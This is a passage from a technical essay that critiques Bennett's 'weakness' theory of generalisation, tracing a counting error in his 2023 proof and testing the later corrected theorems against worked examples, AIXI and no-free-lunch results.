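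A flexible classifier could become very weak by accepting every output for every unfamiliar input. This would be consistent with the training data, but the second network would then learn nothing about how to respond to new inputs. In the formal theory, the vocabulary limits which policies exist, so a neural version would need an equivalent limit. The architecture might provide one, but modern networks can represent so many functions that this limit may not be strict enough.

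The weakness of a large network is also hard to measure. For a classifier of 100-bit strings, an exact count would have to cover about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. One could estimate the proportion that the network accepts by testing a random sample, but the sample could easily miss rare cases that matter. Bennett lists estimating weakness in approximate models as a topic for future research.

According to the 2022 preprint, an upcoming paper would implement the classifier idea. Bennett's 2025 survey recommends w-maxing as one of the main approaches to general intelligence, but the only evidence it gives for better generalisation is still the binary arithmetic experiments.

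## The proof that the weakest hypothesis is best, and its correction

The arithmetic experiments give weakness some support, but Bennett's main argument for it is a theorem that, if all tasks are equally likely, a learner has the best chance of generalising when it picks the weakest policy that is correct for its examples. His 2023 proof contains a counting error, which he has since acknowledged. His first correction does not fix it. A newer version of the theorem is valid, but only because it changes what counts as success.

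### The argument of 2023

The learner knows the child task completely, including its inputs $I$ and correct outputs $O$. About the parent task it knows only that it contains the child. Bennett assumes a uniform distribution, in which every task that the language can express is equally likely. The chance that a policy generalises is then the fraction of possible parents for which it is correct. He works out this fraction as follows:

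1. Collect all the statements that do not complete any of the child's inputs. Call this set $U$, the *unseen* statements, because they can become outputs only when new inputs arrive.
2. For a policy $\pi$ that is correct for the child, find the unseen statements that it allows, $U\cap E_\pi$.
3. Observe that this set grows with weakness, because $|E_\pi| = |O| + |U\cap E_\pi|$ for every correct policy.
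4. Take $2^{|U|}$, the number of subsets of $U$, as the number of tasks the learner might face beyond the child, and $2^{|U\cap E_\pi|}$ as the number of those to which $\pi$ generalises.

Dividing one number by the other gives the claimed probability:

$$P(\pi \text{ is correct for the parent}) = \frac{2^{|U\cap E_\pi|}}{2^{|U|}}.$$

Each further unseen statement that a policy allows doubles its chance of generalising, so the weakest correct policy has the best chance. In the eleven-state example from the previous section, 12 of the 98 statements complete one of the four inputs, which leaves 86 unseen. The policy {c, s} allows 7 of these and {c, t, u} allows 8. The formula gives them chances of $2^{-79}$ and $2^{-78}$, so the weaker policy is twice as likely to generalise.

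In the 2023 paper, Bennett gives a separate argument that choosing the weakest policy is *necessary*. If a policy is correct for the parent, its extension must contain all of the parent's correct outputs, so a policy whose extension is too small will fail. The weakest policy is the most likely to have a large enough extension, and Bennett concludes that a learner must choose it to have the best chance.

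That conclusion does not follow, because a policy with a large enough extension can still be wrong. When the parent adds the input {p1}, as in the previous section, {c, s} and {c, t, u} both have extensions large enough to contain its two correct outputs, but only {c, s} is correct. The argument is also unnecessary, because if the formula were right, the chance of success would rise with each unseen statement a policy allows, and any learner with the best possible chance would have to pick a weakest policy.

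### The miscount

Steps 1 to 3 are right, but step 4 is wrong. A policy is correct for a task only if it allows *exactly* the correct outputs. For any set of parent inputs $I'$, the policy $\pi$ allows one set of outputs, $E_{I'}\cap E_\pi$, so it is correct for exactly one task with those inputs, the one whose correct outputs are that set.

For example, suppose the parent adds the single input {c, t, u}. The policy {c, t, u} allows all nine completions of this input, so it is correct only if all nine are correct outputs. The policy {c, s} allows only {c, s, t, u}, so it is correct only if that is the only correct output. Each policy is correct for one parent with these inputs, even though the first allows nine outputs and the second allows one.

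The same is true however many inputs the parent adds. The number of parents for which a policy is correct is therefore the number of ways to add inputs, which is the same for every policy. In the eleven-state example, 94 statements are not yet inputs, and the parent may add any non-empty selection of them, so every correct policy has $2^{94}-1$ parents. If all tasks are equally likely, weakness makes no difference.

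The number $2^{|U\cap E_\pi|}$ instead counts the sets of unseen statements that the policy allows in full. This includes cases in which the policy also allows wrong outputs, which make it incorrect by definition.

A world with two states is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the fact a is true in one state and the fact b in the other. The language then has three statements: the empty one, {a} and {b}. Any of the eight sets of these statements can serve as inputs, and pairing each set with its possible choices of correct outputs gives 41 tasks. Each statement is a correct policy for eight of these tasks, one for each set of inputs.

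The 2023 paper gives very different numbers for this world. In a remark after the proofs, Bennett uses the same kind of count to define a prior, $2^{|E_\pi|}/2^{|L_v|}$, for the probability that a statement generalises to a randomly drawn task. The prior is 1 for the empty statement and 1/4 each for {a} and {b}. But the empty statement allows every output, so it is wrong for any task that has an incorrect output. Bennett also says that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements sum to one, but those of {a} and {b} sum to 1/2. The prior is computable, as he points out, but it is not the probability that a statement generalises to a randomly drawn task.

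The error also affects a later definition in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, where Bennett scores a proxy by counting the pairs of policies it ranks differently from their true chances of generalising to a random task. He relies on the 2023 proofs to state that no proxy does better than weakness. But the true chances are all equal, so a proxy that ranks every pair as a tie makes no errors, while weakness makes one for every pair in which it ranks one policy above the other.

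### The corrected proof

Bennett and colleagues published a corrected proof in the appendix to *Why is anything conscious?*. A footnote credits Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, with pointing out that Bennett had miscounted the tasks. Bennett calls this a "significant error" and explains that he had been counting what he now calls *policy tasks*, without saying so.

The policy task of $\pi$ is the largest task whose correct outputs are the whole extension $E_\pi$, so that the policy allows only correct outputs whatever the input. The new proof uses this idea as follows:

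1. The unknown parent is either the policy task of one of the child's correct policies or a child of such a policy task.
2. A policy that is correct for a task is also correct for that task's children.
3. The learner should therefore choose the policy whose policy task has the most children.
4. Two tasks are *equivalent* if they have the same correct outputs, and equivalent tasks count as one.
5. With this rule, the number of parents for which $\pi$ is correct is $2^{|U\cap E_\pi|}$.

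The formula for the probability is unchanged, but the argument for it now depends on merging tasks that differ only in their inputs. Bennett and colleagues justify the merging by saying that such tasks have the same goal in different circumstances.

This rule is strange because the theory defines correctness by inputs as well as outputs. In the eleven-state example, the child task's inputs {r}, {a} and {b} have no correct outputs. Dropping them leaves the same single correct output, {c, s, t, u}, so the smaller task is equivalent to the original. But the policy {c} is correct for the smaller task and wrong for the original, where it allows {c, r}, so it is unclear whether {c} generalises to the merged task. In the counts below, policies get the benefit of the doubt, and a policy is credited with a set of correct outputs if it is correct for at least one parent that has them.

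### From parent to child

The claim that a policy correct for a parent is always correct for the child is false under the paper's definitions. A child's correct outputs only have to be among the parent's, so an output can be correct for the parent but incorrect for the child, even for an input they share.

The policy {c} is a counterexample. We can extend the eleven-state task by adding the input {p1} and making the correct outputs all the statements that contain c and complete one of the five inputs. The larger task is a parent of the original because it includes all the original inputs and {c, s, t, u} is still a correct output. The policy {c} is correct for the parent but wrong for the child, where {c, r} is not a correct output.

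Requiring the child to include all of the parent's correct outputs for the inputs they share would repair this step, but it would not favour weaker policies. The condition is reasonable, since a learner can hardly avoid mistakes if the rules for old inputs may change. However, the policy task of any policy has every statement as an input, and for each selection of those inputs the policy is correct for exactly one child that meets the condition. Without the merging rule, the number of such children is therefore again the same for every policy.

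### Which sets of outputs are possible

The merging rule makes the count depend on the policy, but the formula for this dependence is wrong. It counts every subset of the unseen statements a policy allows as a possible set of correct outputs that the parent adds. Most of these subsets are impossible for a task that has a correct policy.

Suppose a task has a correct policy and {c, t, u, q1} is a correct output. The larger statement {c, t, u, q1, q2} completes the same input, and it contains the policy because the smaller statement does. The policy therefore allows it, so it must also be a correct output. In general, if a task has a correct policy, every completion of a correct output must also be correct. A set of outputs with this property is *closed under completion*.

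The policy {c, s} allows seven unseen statements: {c, s} itself, {c, s, t}, {c, s, u}, and one for each of p1 to p4. None of the other six contains another, so the parent can add any combination of them, which gives 64 sets, counting the one where it adds nothing. If it adds {c, s}, it must add all seven, which gives one more. So there are 65 possible sets of correct outputs.

The eight unseen statements that {c, t, u} allows are much more entangled, because each consists of c, t and u with some subset of {q1, q2, q3}. If the parent adds {c, t, u, q1}, it must also add the three larger statements that contain q1. Only 20 of the 256 subsets are closed:

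- one adds nothing;
- eight add the statement with all three q-facts, alone or with some of the three statements that have exactly two;
- ten also include at least one statement with a single q-fact;
- one adds everything, including {c, t, u}.

So the shorter policy is correct for 65 distinct sets of outputs and the weaker policy for 20, whereas the formula gives 128 and 256. Under the rule that Bennett and colleagues introduced to preserve the theorem, the weakest policy is the worse choice here by more than three to one.

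This does not show that description length is the better proxy. If the world had only the facts p1 and p2 instead of p1 to p4, {c, s} would have $2^4+1=17$ possible sets, and the weaker policy would have more, with 20. The count depends on how the unseen statements overlap, which neither length nor weakness measures.

The formula would be right if only complete outputs counted, meaning those to which no fact can be added. No complete output contains another, so every subset of them is closed. But weakness would then have to count only complete outputs too. By that measure {c, s} is the weaker policy, since it allows five complete outputs (one seen, four unseen) and {c, t, u} allows two (one seen, one unseen). It would also score higher under the formula, $2^4$ to $2^1$. This version fits the arithmetic experiments quite well, since their outputs were whole eight-bit strings, but Bennett defines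 weakness differently.

### A version that holds

*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) proves a theorem with a more lenient test. Bennett now calls weakness "freedom", because people disliked the old name. A model permits certain outputs in each context, such as a prompt, and its policy is the set of outputs it excludes. A completion of the policy may exclude more outputs, but must leave at least one in every context. For a context with $a$ permitted outputs, there are $2^a-1$ ways to choose which outputs to leave, and the policy's weakness is the product of these numbers over all contexts.

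In each unseen context, the future demands a random non-empty set of outputs from a fixed list of $m$, with every such set equally likely and the contexts independent. The policy succeeds if it permits everything that the future demands:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{c\ \text{unseen}} \frac{2^{a_c}-1}{2^m-1}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the number of outputs that the policy permits in context $c$. If one unseen context has three possible outputs, seven different future demands are possible. A policy that permits one output meets one of these demands, a policy that permits two meets three, and a policy that permits all three meets all seven. Policies that agree on the contexts already seen therefore rank exactly by weakness.

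The same reasoning works for the statements in the original theory. Suppose the parent adds a random subset of $U$ as requirements, with every subset equally likely, and a policy succeeds if it allows every requirement in the subset. Its chance of success is then $2^{|U\cap E_\pi|}/2^{|U|}$. This is the 2023 formula, which is correct for this question but not for the one it was originally used to answer.

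It is not even necessary for every subset to be equally likely. Bennett refers to a broader result for requirements that are *exchangeable*, which in the finite case means that the probability of a set of requirements depends only on how many there are. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) makes a similar claim, that the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal under such requirements, meaning that it has the highest expected success. The finite case is easy to check. If the future adds $k$ of $n$ unseen statements at random, a policy that allows $b$ of them succeeds with probability

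$$\binom{b}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and this never falls as $b$ increases.

How much weakness helps depends on $k$. With one requirement in the eleven-state example, {c, s} succeeds with probability 7/86, or 8.1%, and {c, t, u} with probability 8/86, or 9.3%. With eight requirements, only {c, t, u} can succeed. If all subsets are equally likely, the typical number of requirements is about 43, so both policies almost always fail. The weaker policy, {c, t, u}, is still twice as likely to succeed, but its chance is about one in $3\times10^{23}$.

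### What leniency leaves out

The new theorem holds because a policy is not penalized for allowing wrong outputs in unseen contexts. Bennett acknowledges this, and adds that a theorem about exact correctness would also need to specify which outputs are forbidden. In the example with three outputs, suppose that every output that is not required is forbidden. Each policy then matches exactly one of the seven possible requirements, so all policies succeed with probability 1/7 and weaker ones have no advantage, as in the original setting.

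An agent usually also has to choose one of the permitted outputs, so permitting the right one is not enough. Suppose that ten outputs are possible in a new context, and that only one of them, chosen at random, is right. A policy that permits all ten is certain to pass the lenient test, while a policy that permits two has a 20% chance. But if the agent picks at random from the permitted outputs, it is right 10% of the time under either policy. The policy that permits two includes the right output only 20% of the time, and the agent then has a 50% chance of picking it.

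The same paper contains a formula that confirms this. If a model draws $K$ outputs at random from the $a$ that it permits, and one of $m$ equally likely outputs is the target, the chance that at least one draw hits the target is

$$\frac{a}{m}\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1a\Big)^K\Big].$$

For $K=1$ this probability is $1/m$ for every $a$. With two draws and ten possible targets, it is 10% for a policy that permits one output, 15% for two and 19% for all ten. So in this setting weakness helps an agent that gets several tries, but not one that has to be right the first time. Bennett's new experiments also match this setting. Selecting models partly by weakness improved results in 29 of 30 synthetic tests, but each model had eight tries at every target, and the tests were designed to make all outputs equally common in the new contexts.

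A lenient test suits some purposes. A designer choosing a general framework for others to specialise later may want to avoid ruling anything out, and a search program that can test its candidates benefits from having the right one on its list. But a medical system that must recommend one treatment gets no guidance from a policy that permits every treatment.

The result also depends on how future demands are combined. Bennett notes that the ranking can reverse if they come from a single pool covering all contexts. For example, suppose there are four unseen contexts with six possible outputs each. Policy A permits two outputs in every context, while policy B permits six in one context and one in each of the others.

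| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted outputs in the four contexts | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 1, 1, 1 |
| Weakness over these contexts | $3\times3\times3\times3=81$ | $63\times1\times1\times1=63$ |
| Permitted pairs of context and output | 8 | 9 |

If each context has its own non-empty demand, policy A is more likely to succeed than policy B, by 81 to 63. If the demands are instead a random subset of all 24 pairs of context and output, B is twice as likely to succeed, because it permits one more pair. A is the weaker policy in Bennett's sense, so even with the lenient test, the theorem holds only if the demands match the way weakness is measured.

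### One example under three counts

The next table applies the three ways of counting to all five correct policies in the eleven-state example. Neither the example nor the counts come from Bennett.

| Policy | Unseen statements allowed | Parents, as pairs of inputs and outputs | Distinct sets of correct outputs | Subsets of unseen statements allowed in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {c, s} | 7 | $2^{94}-1$ | 65 | 128 |
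| {c, t, u} | 8 | $2^{94}-1$ | 20 | 256 |
| {c, s, t} | 1 | $2^{94}-1$ | 2 | 2 |
| {c, s, u} | 1 | $2^{94}-1$ | 2 | 2 |
| {c, s, t, u} | 0 | $2^{94}-1$ | 1 | 1 |

If every pair of inputs and outputs is equally likely, all five policies are equally good, including {c, s, t, u}, which only repeats the known answer. If every distinct set of correct outputs is equally likely, the shortest policy is best. If the future contains a random subset of the unseen statements and wrong outputs are ignored, the weakest policy is best, by 2 to 1 over the next best.

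All three can be described as treating the possible futures equally, but they differ in what they count as a possible future. "Uniform" therefore defines a weighting only once someone has specified which things count as separate cases, just as indifference between an apple, an orange and a carrot fixed no probabilities until someone had chosen a code.

### Optimality compared with AIXI's

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Bennett states the result differently, writing that if tasks are uniformly distributed, no proxy does at least as well as weakness in all tasks and strictly better in at least one. This is Pareto optimality, which turned out to be trivial for AIXI. It is trivial here too, provided that each proxy breaks ties in a fixed way.

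Suppose that for some child task, one proxy chooses the policy $\pi$ and a rival chooses a different policy $\rho$. Form a parent by adding the statements $\pi$ and $\rho$ to the inputs, and let its correct outputs be exactly those that $\pi$ allows. Then $\pi$ is correct. If $\rho$ were also correct, each policy would have to allow the other as an output, so each would contain the other and they would be the same policy. The rival proxy therefore fails on this parent, so it does not do at least as well as the first proxy in every case.

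This argument does not depend on weakness, so it applies equally to description length, or to an arbitrary proxy such as the number of vowels in a policy. It also does not require a uniform distribution, so the miscount does not affect it. As with AIXI, only a claim about averages can single out one method.

The lenient theorem establishes optimality relative to a vocabulary and a way of drawing requirements, much as AIXI is optimal under its own prior. Its advantage is that a computer can carry out the whole procedure, at least for a small vocabulary.

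But the theorem covers far less than AIXI's average over all computable environments. It concerns a single choice of policy in a finite language, and the policy either succeeds or fails, with no reward over time. Bennett suggests that one output can encode a whole plan, but even then the theorem would show only that the policy allows the required plans, not that the agent picks one of them.

The theorem does not involve exploration, because the learner is given the child task and its actions do not influence which examples it sees. If a learner that chose weak policies had to gather its own data, it would face AIXI's exploration problem, and the proof provides no method for exploring.

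Solomonoff's theorem is a better comparison, since it also concerns learning from data that the learner does not choose. But Solomonoff's bound holds for every computable source, whereas the theorem for weakness does not guarantee anything about a particular parent, and the weakest policy may fail there.

The learner can then add the failed case to its examples and choose again. If one of the five policies in the eleven-state example is correct for the parent, and every failure rules out the policy that caused it, the learner makes at most four wrong choices. That limit holds for any proxy, because it depends only on the number of policies. Weakness can reduce the expected number of wrong choices only if the tasks the learner meets resemble those the theorem assumes.

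## Uniform tasks, the choice of vocabulary and the claim to objectivity

Bennett does not accept that weakness depends on its vocabulary the way AIXI depends on its universal machine. In his view, a universal machine is an arbitrary interpreter, whereas an agent's body fixes its vocabulary and an impartial world makes all tasks equally likely. He therefore calls his results objective.

### An agent without an interpreter

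*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) describes an AI system with three functions: the software $f_1$, the hardware $f_2$ that interprets it, and the environment $f_3$ in which it succeeds or fails. Its performance is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Suppose a program outputs a 1 and a robot gets a reward for turning left. The program succeeds if the hardware translates 1 as "left" and fails if it translates 1 as "right". A claim about the program alone therefore can't establish how well the system will perform.

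He calls the habit of treating software as a mind apart from its hardware "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the mind moves the body through the pineal gland. He instead rearranges the functions as $f_2(f_3(f_1))$. The interpreter is now the laws of nature, which run the environment, and the agent is part of that environment. His definitions therefore begin with states of the world and treat inputs, outputs and policies as sets of facts about those states.

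A related complaint about AIXI applies whichever machine is chosen. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* attributes it to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In AIXI's hypotheses, only sensory bits and action bits pass between the agent and its surroundings, but any real approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that its surroundings could alter or damage. Treating the agent as part of the world is a sensible response.

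It is less clear that it answers Leike and Hutter's result about bad priors, which Bennett had already cited in 2022 as showing that claims about AIXI are subjective. AIXI uses its universal machine to measure the simplicity of hypotheses, not to turn its decisions into physical actions. Two robots with different hardware would choose the same actions if both could run AIXI with the same universal machine, and a machine that gave them a dogmatic prior would mislead both. So the result concerns the language in which an agent weighs hypotheses. An agent inside the world also needs such a language, which in Bennett's theory is the vocabulary.

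### When every fact has a name

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett considers a vocabulary that contains every possible fact, meaning every set of states. For any statement $l$, this vocabulary has a single fact $f$ that is true in exactly the states where $l$ is true. He concludes that every policy has a form of length one, so length cannot help to choose between policies. On this view, differences in complexity appear only when a limited vocabulary leaves out some of these facts.

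The proof treats $l$ and $\{f\}$ as equivalent because they have the same extension. Under the paper's definition, they can have the same extension only if they are the same statement. Every statement belongs to its own extension, so if the two extensions were equal, $l$ would contain $\{f\}$ and $\{f\}$ would contain $l$. The step needs a looser sense of "equivalent" that means true in the same states.

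Statements that are equivalent in the looser sense can differ in weakness. For example, a world with three states has eight possible facts, and each state makes four of them true.

| Statement | True in states | Length | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {"1"} | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| {"1 or 2", "1 or 3"} | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| {"1 or 2"} | 1, 2 | 1 | 14 |
| {"1 or 2", "1, 2 or 3"} | 1, 2 | 2 | 7 |

The first two statements rule out the same states, but the shorter one is twice as weak. This holds in every vocabulary. Let $N$ be the number of sets of facts that can be true together somewhere in the states where $l$ is true. Each fact in $l$ is true in all those states, so including it or leaving it out never makes a set impossible. Exactly one in $2^{|l|}$ of the sets therefore contains all of $l$, and the weakness of $l$ is

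$$|E_l| = \frac{N}{2^{|l|}}.$$

Among statements that are true in the same states, each extra fact, even a trivial one, halves the weakness. The last row of the table only adds "1, 2 or 3", which is always true, to the row above it, but the resulting statement is less weak than the first one, which is true in a single state. Weakness as Bennett defines it is thus partly a measure of form, although he presents it as a measure of function, in contrast to length.

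One repair is to treat statements as the same whenever they are true in the same states, and to write each as a single fact. Length then carries no information, as he claims, and in a finite world the weaker policy is the one that is true in more states. But this changes which policy is weakest. In the eleven-state example, {c, s} is true in five states and {c, t, u} in two, so {c, s} would be the weaker policy, whereas the original definition favours {c, t, u}.

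The argument also depends on counting facts instead of bits. Naming one of the eight facts takes three bits if all the names are equally long, so the tie remains in a small world. With infinitely many facts, no binary code can give them all equally long names. This still leaves the choice of code open, which is the part of Bennett's conclusion that seems right.

### Why short rules might still work

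For finite vocabularies, Bennett claims only that length and weakness can be correlated. In his example, two facts, a and b, are sometimes true together. The statements {a} and {b} each have length 1 and weakness 2, while {a, b} has length 2 and weakness 1. The shorter statements are weaker, but only because they are parts of the longer one. In the eleven-state example, which also has a finite vocabulary, the shortest policy is not the weakest.

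He thinks the two usually go together because limited systems that need versatile policies come to express weak policies in short forms. The two would then be correlated because they share a cause, just as ambulance rides are correlated with dying because serious injuries lead to both.

This is plausible, but word length could instead depend on how often people use a word, since an efficient code gives short names to whatever its users mention often. General terms apply to more things, so people use them more, and both explanations predict that "dog" will be shorter than "wire-haired dachshund". The predictions differ for specific things that people mention often. "Sun" is a very short word that normally refers to one object, which fits the frequency explanation better. Bennett's causal claim also relies on his 2023 proof that weakness produces generalisation, so the counting error in that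 proof affects the claim too.

### One world, two vocabularies

If the vocabulary now plays the role that the universal machine did, changing it should sometimes change which policy is weakest. A small example about berries, which is not Bennett's, shows that this can happen.

There are six berries. One is red and sweet. Two are red but not sweet, one of them spotted and the other striped. Two are sweet but not red, one smelling of mint and the other of honey. The last is bitter. In each state of the world, a bird has one berry in front of it and either eats it or leaves it.

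Two birds live in this world, and both can register "eat", "red", "sweet" and "bitter". The first bird also sees markings but cannot smell, while the second smells mint and honey but cannot see markings. They face the same child task. The inputs are {red, sweet} and {bitter}, and the only correct output is {eat, red, sweet}. The policy {eat} fails because it allows the bird to eat the bitter berry, which leaves three correct policies.

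| Policy | Length | Weakness for the first bird | Weakness for the second bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {eat, red} | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| {eat, sweet} | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {eat, red, sweet} | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For the first bird, {eat, red} has four completions: itself, and one each with "sweet", "spotted" and "striped". For the second bird it has only two, because that bird's vocabulary lacks "spotted" and "striped". So the first bird learns to eat red berries and the second learns to eat sweet ones, although both saw the same examples and neither misperceived anything. The two rules tie on description length for both birds.

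The difference can be as large as we like. If one of the red berries had ten markings that the first bird could register separately, and the other had none, the weakness of {eat, red} would be 1,025, against 2 for {eat, sweet}. Further examples may correct for a bad choice of vocabulary, as they may for a bad choice of universal machine. For example, a spotted berry that the bird must not eat would rule out {eat, red}, however weak it was.

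### The body as an answer

Bennett replies that nobody chooses the vocabulary, because the body determines it. A bird without a sense of smell cannot adopt a vocabulary with "mint" in it. His 2025 survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, accepts that every embodiment biases a system in some way, so the berry example does not contradict his position. For a given body, there would still be a fact about which policy is weakest.

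That is a reasonable sense of "objective", but a body does not determine a single vocabulary. For example, a vocabulary for a machine with two switches could have the facts "switch 1 is on" and "switch 2 is on", or it could have "switch 1 is on" and "the switches differ". If we add the opposite of each fact, either vocabulary can identify all four states of the machine. Bennett's definition lets any set of facts about a machine serve as its vocabulary.

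He also suggests listing every possible fact about one specific computer. This would remove the choice of vocabulary, but even a computer with ten switches has 1,024 states and so $2^{1024}$ facts, or about $10^{308}$. Nobody could search the policies of such a language, and its statements would still have the odd dependence on length described above.

A defender of AIXI could make the same reply, because an agent's physical computer has an instruction set that could define the universal machine used to measure program length. The measure would then be as objective as a vocabulary fixed by the body, but this would still not settle whether the resulting preferences suit the world.

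### The upper bound on intelligent behaviour

Bennett does compare vocabularies, to get what he calls an objective upper bound on intelligent behaviour. He starts with a task described with every possible fact. Choosing a vocabulary turns it into a particular version with its own correct policies. The *utility* of that version is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. His proposition is that the most intelligent choice is a vocabulary with the highest utility, together with the weakest correct policy in it.

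Utility is $4-1=3$ for both birds, so the bound does not distinguish between their vocabularies, although they lead to different rules. If the first bird also has a clock, it can register "daytime", which has nothing to do with berries. Each statement can then occur with or without the new fact, so the weakness of {eat, red} doubles to 8 and the number of correct outputs doubles to 2. Utility rises to 6, but the bird still learns the same rule. Bennett acknowledges that utility can rise merely because the language has grown, and says that higher utility helps only up to a point.

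He holds that utility is greatest when the vocabulary contains every fact. In a world with infinitely many states, that vocabulary makes every extension infinite, and all policies made of finitely many facts have extensions of the same infinite size. The bound therefore can't rank anything unless the world is finite. Even then, he says, it is unattainable in practice because no physical system could hold such a vocabulary.

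The proposition bounds how much room a task leaves for weak policies, but it does not limit an agent's reward, the number of tasks it can learn or how fast it learns them. The connection to generalisation comes from the faulty 2023 proof, or from the later theorem if one accepts its lenient test. Bennett infers that artificial general intelligence "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". Bodies do have physical limits, but his bound gives no figure for any machine, and a system could be far below it and still outperform people.

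### What follows if every task is equally likely

The other part of Bennett's case is the uniform distribution over tasks, which the *no-free-lunch theorems* also usually assume. These theorems show that no learner predicts unseen answers better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

A case with three yes-or-no questions has few enough combinations of answers to count. The learner has seen that the answer to the first is "yes", which leaves four combinations for the other two, all assumed to be equally likely. The table gives scores for two learners that must name an answer to each question, and for three policies that only have to permit the right answers.

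| True answers | Right if the learner says "yes, yes" | Right if it says "no, no" | Permits only "yes, yes" | Permits either answer, then "yes" | Permits everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| no, no | 0 | 2 | fails | fails | succeeds |
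| Average | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first learner continues the pattern and the second does the opposite, but both get one answer right on average. So does any other learner, since each unseen answer is "yes" in exactly half of the remaining cases. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count. If there are $n$ questions with $k$ possible answers each, and the learner has seen $m$ of them, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. For any unseen question, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible answer, a share of $1/k$.

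The last three columns show why this does not contradict the corrected theorem for weakness. A policy that permits more answers is more likely to permit the right ones, even under a uniform distribution. But this advantage disappears when the learner has to use its policy to give a single answer to each question. The same kind of counting refutes the 2023 theorem, which required a policy to allow exactly the correct outputs.

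Restricting the learner to a small class of hypotheses does not avoid the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. The function $x$ predicts 0. The function $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits equally well and predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 361 members, but fixing the two leading terms of the second and varying the rest also produces a class of 361. Limiting the size of the class protects against overfitting but gives no reason to expect the class to contain a good rule.

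### Uniformity as impartiality

Bennett defends the uniform distribution by saying that any other would mean the environment "prefers" some goals. He argues that the environment determines what exists but is otherwise impartial, and that we should model this impartiality by making all tasks equally likely.

This seems to confuse preference with frequency. Birds may meet red berries more often than blue ones simply because of where the berries grow, and an unequal distribution that describes this is not a value judgement.

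The vocabulary also affects what counts as impartial. The first bird's language can express separate tasks about spotted and striped berries but none about mint and honey, while the second bird's language does the reverse. A uniform distribution over tasks therefore gives more weight to distinctions among red berries in the first bird's language and among sweet berries in the second's.

Uniformity is also hard to reconcile with Bennett's appeal to natural selection. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population in which each creature computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given one number $x$, and only those that output $x$ survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three numbers correctly. But if the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will answer a new number correctly on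 the fourth day, the same fraction as before any selection. Selection can improve the answers to new numbers only if the initial population favoured some functions, for example those that simple circuits compute.

### Past problems do not settle it

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to learning from experience which kinds of task to expect. Suppose each problem is a function with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, so there are four possible functions, and a learner will face three problems. Even if the learner has fully solved the first two, and both were the same function, four sequences remain, one for each possible third function. If these sequences are equally likely, each function has a probability of 1/4 of being the third.

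In general, after $m$ of $N$ problems, $k^{(N-m)n}$ sequences remain, and each of the $k^n$ possible functions comes next in an equal share of them. "Simple rules have worked before" is therefore not an answer by itself, because it depends on the assumption that future problems will resemble past ones. The same applies to "weak rules have worked before", and so to using the arithmetic experiments as evidence about other tasks. Everyone makes some assumption of this kind, and the theorem shows only that the first one cannot come from data.

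### A prior relative to what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by changing what the prior has to achieve, without trying to show that the world is simple. They ask for a predictor that does almost as well as any method its user could actually have used, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. They call such methods *accessible*, and measure this by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves the method from the information at hand. For someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart, the title is enough to retrieve the whole text. Someone with internet access needs a slightly longer command, and someone with neither needs the text itself.

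Formally, the information at hand is a string $q$ that the universal machine can read at any time. The prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, with access to $q$, produces output beginning with the data $x$. Short programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff's original prior, but programs can now use anything stored in $q$, including other programming languages.

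This also explains the preference for $x$ over $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$. A learner can easily pick the first function after one example. It could pick the second before seeing all three examples only if its code already contained information equivalent to the missing ones.

The theorem mentioned earlier limits how far a rival can get ahead of this predictor. To state it exactly, let $L$ be a predictor's total loss in bits, and let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$. Write $I^q(p:x)$ for the number of bits by which access to $p$ reduces the loss of someone who already has $q$. Then

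$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \;\le\; I^q(p:x) - I^p(q:x) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the universal machine.

Suppose the universal predictor would lose 300 bits on some data if given $q$, 250 if given the rival's code $p$, and 220 if given both. Giving it $p$ as well as $q$ saves $300-220=80$ bits, and giving it $q$ as well as $p$ saves $250-220=30$ bits. The rival can therefore be ahead by at most $80-30=50$ bits, plus the constant.

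The proof is that a universal predictor with access to $p$ can run the rival as one of its hypotheses, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival does. In the example, the rival must therefore lose at least about 250 bits. The 50-bit limit is the difference between 300 and 250, and the two information terms split that difference into the information that each side contains and the other does not. A million random bits in the rival's code make the code very complex, but they don't reduce the rival's loss if they are unrelated to the data.

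This result is consistent with no free lunch. If every sequence is equally likely, the best predictor gives each next bit a probability of one half, and the universal predictor does worse by at most a constant. If the data have a pattern that some accessible method can find, the universal predictor does nearly as well as that method, and so can do much better than always assigning one half. The theorem for weakness, by contrast, identifies the best policy under its assumption about future requirements but does not limit the loss if that assumption is wrong.

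The protection applies only to prediction, and only if the predictor is incomputable. It also depends on how the information in $q$ is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. The library contains the answer to every question, but directions to the right book would be about as long as the book itself, so having the library would not help.

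### Does this justify preferring short programs?

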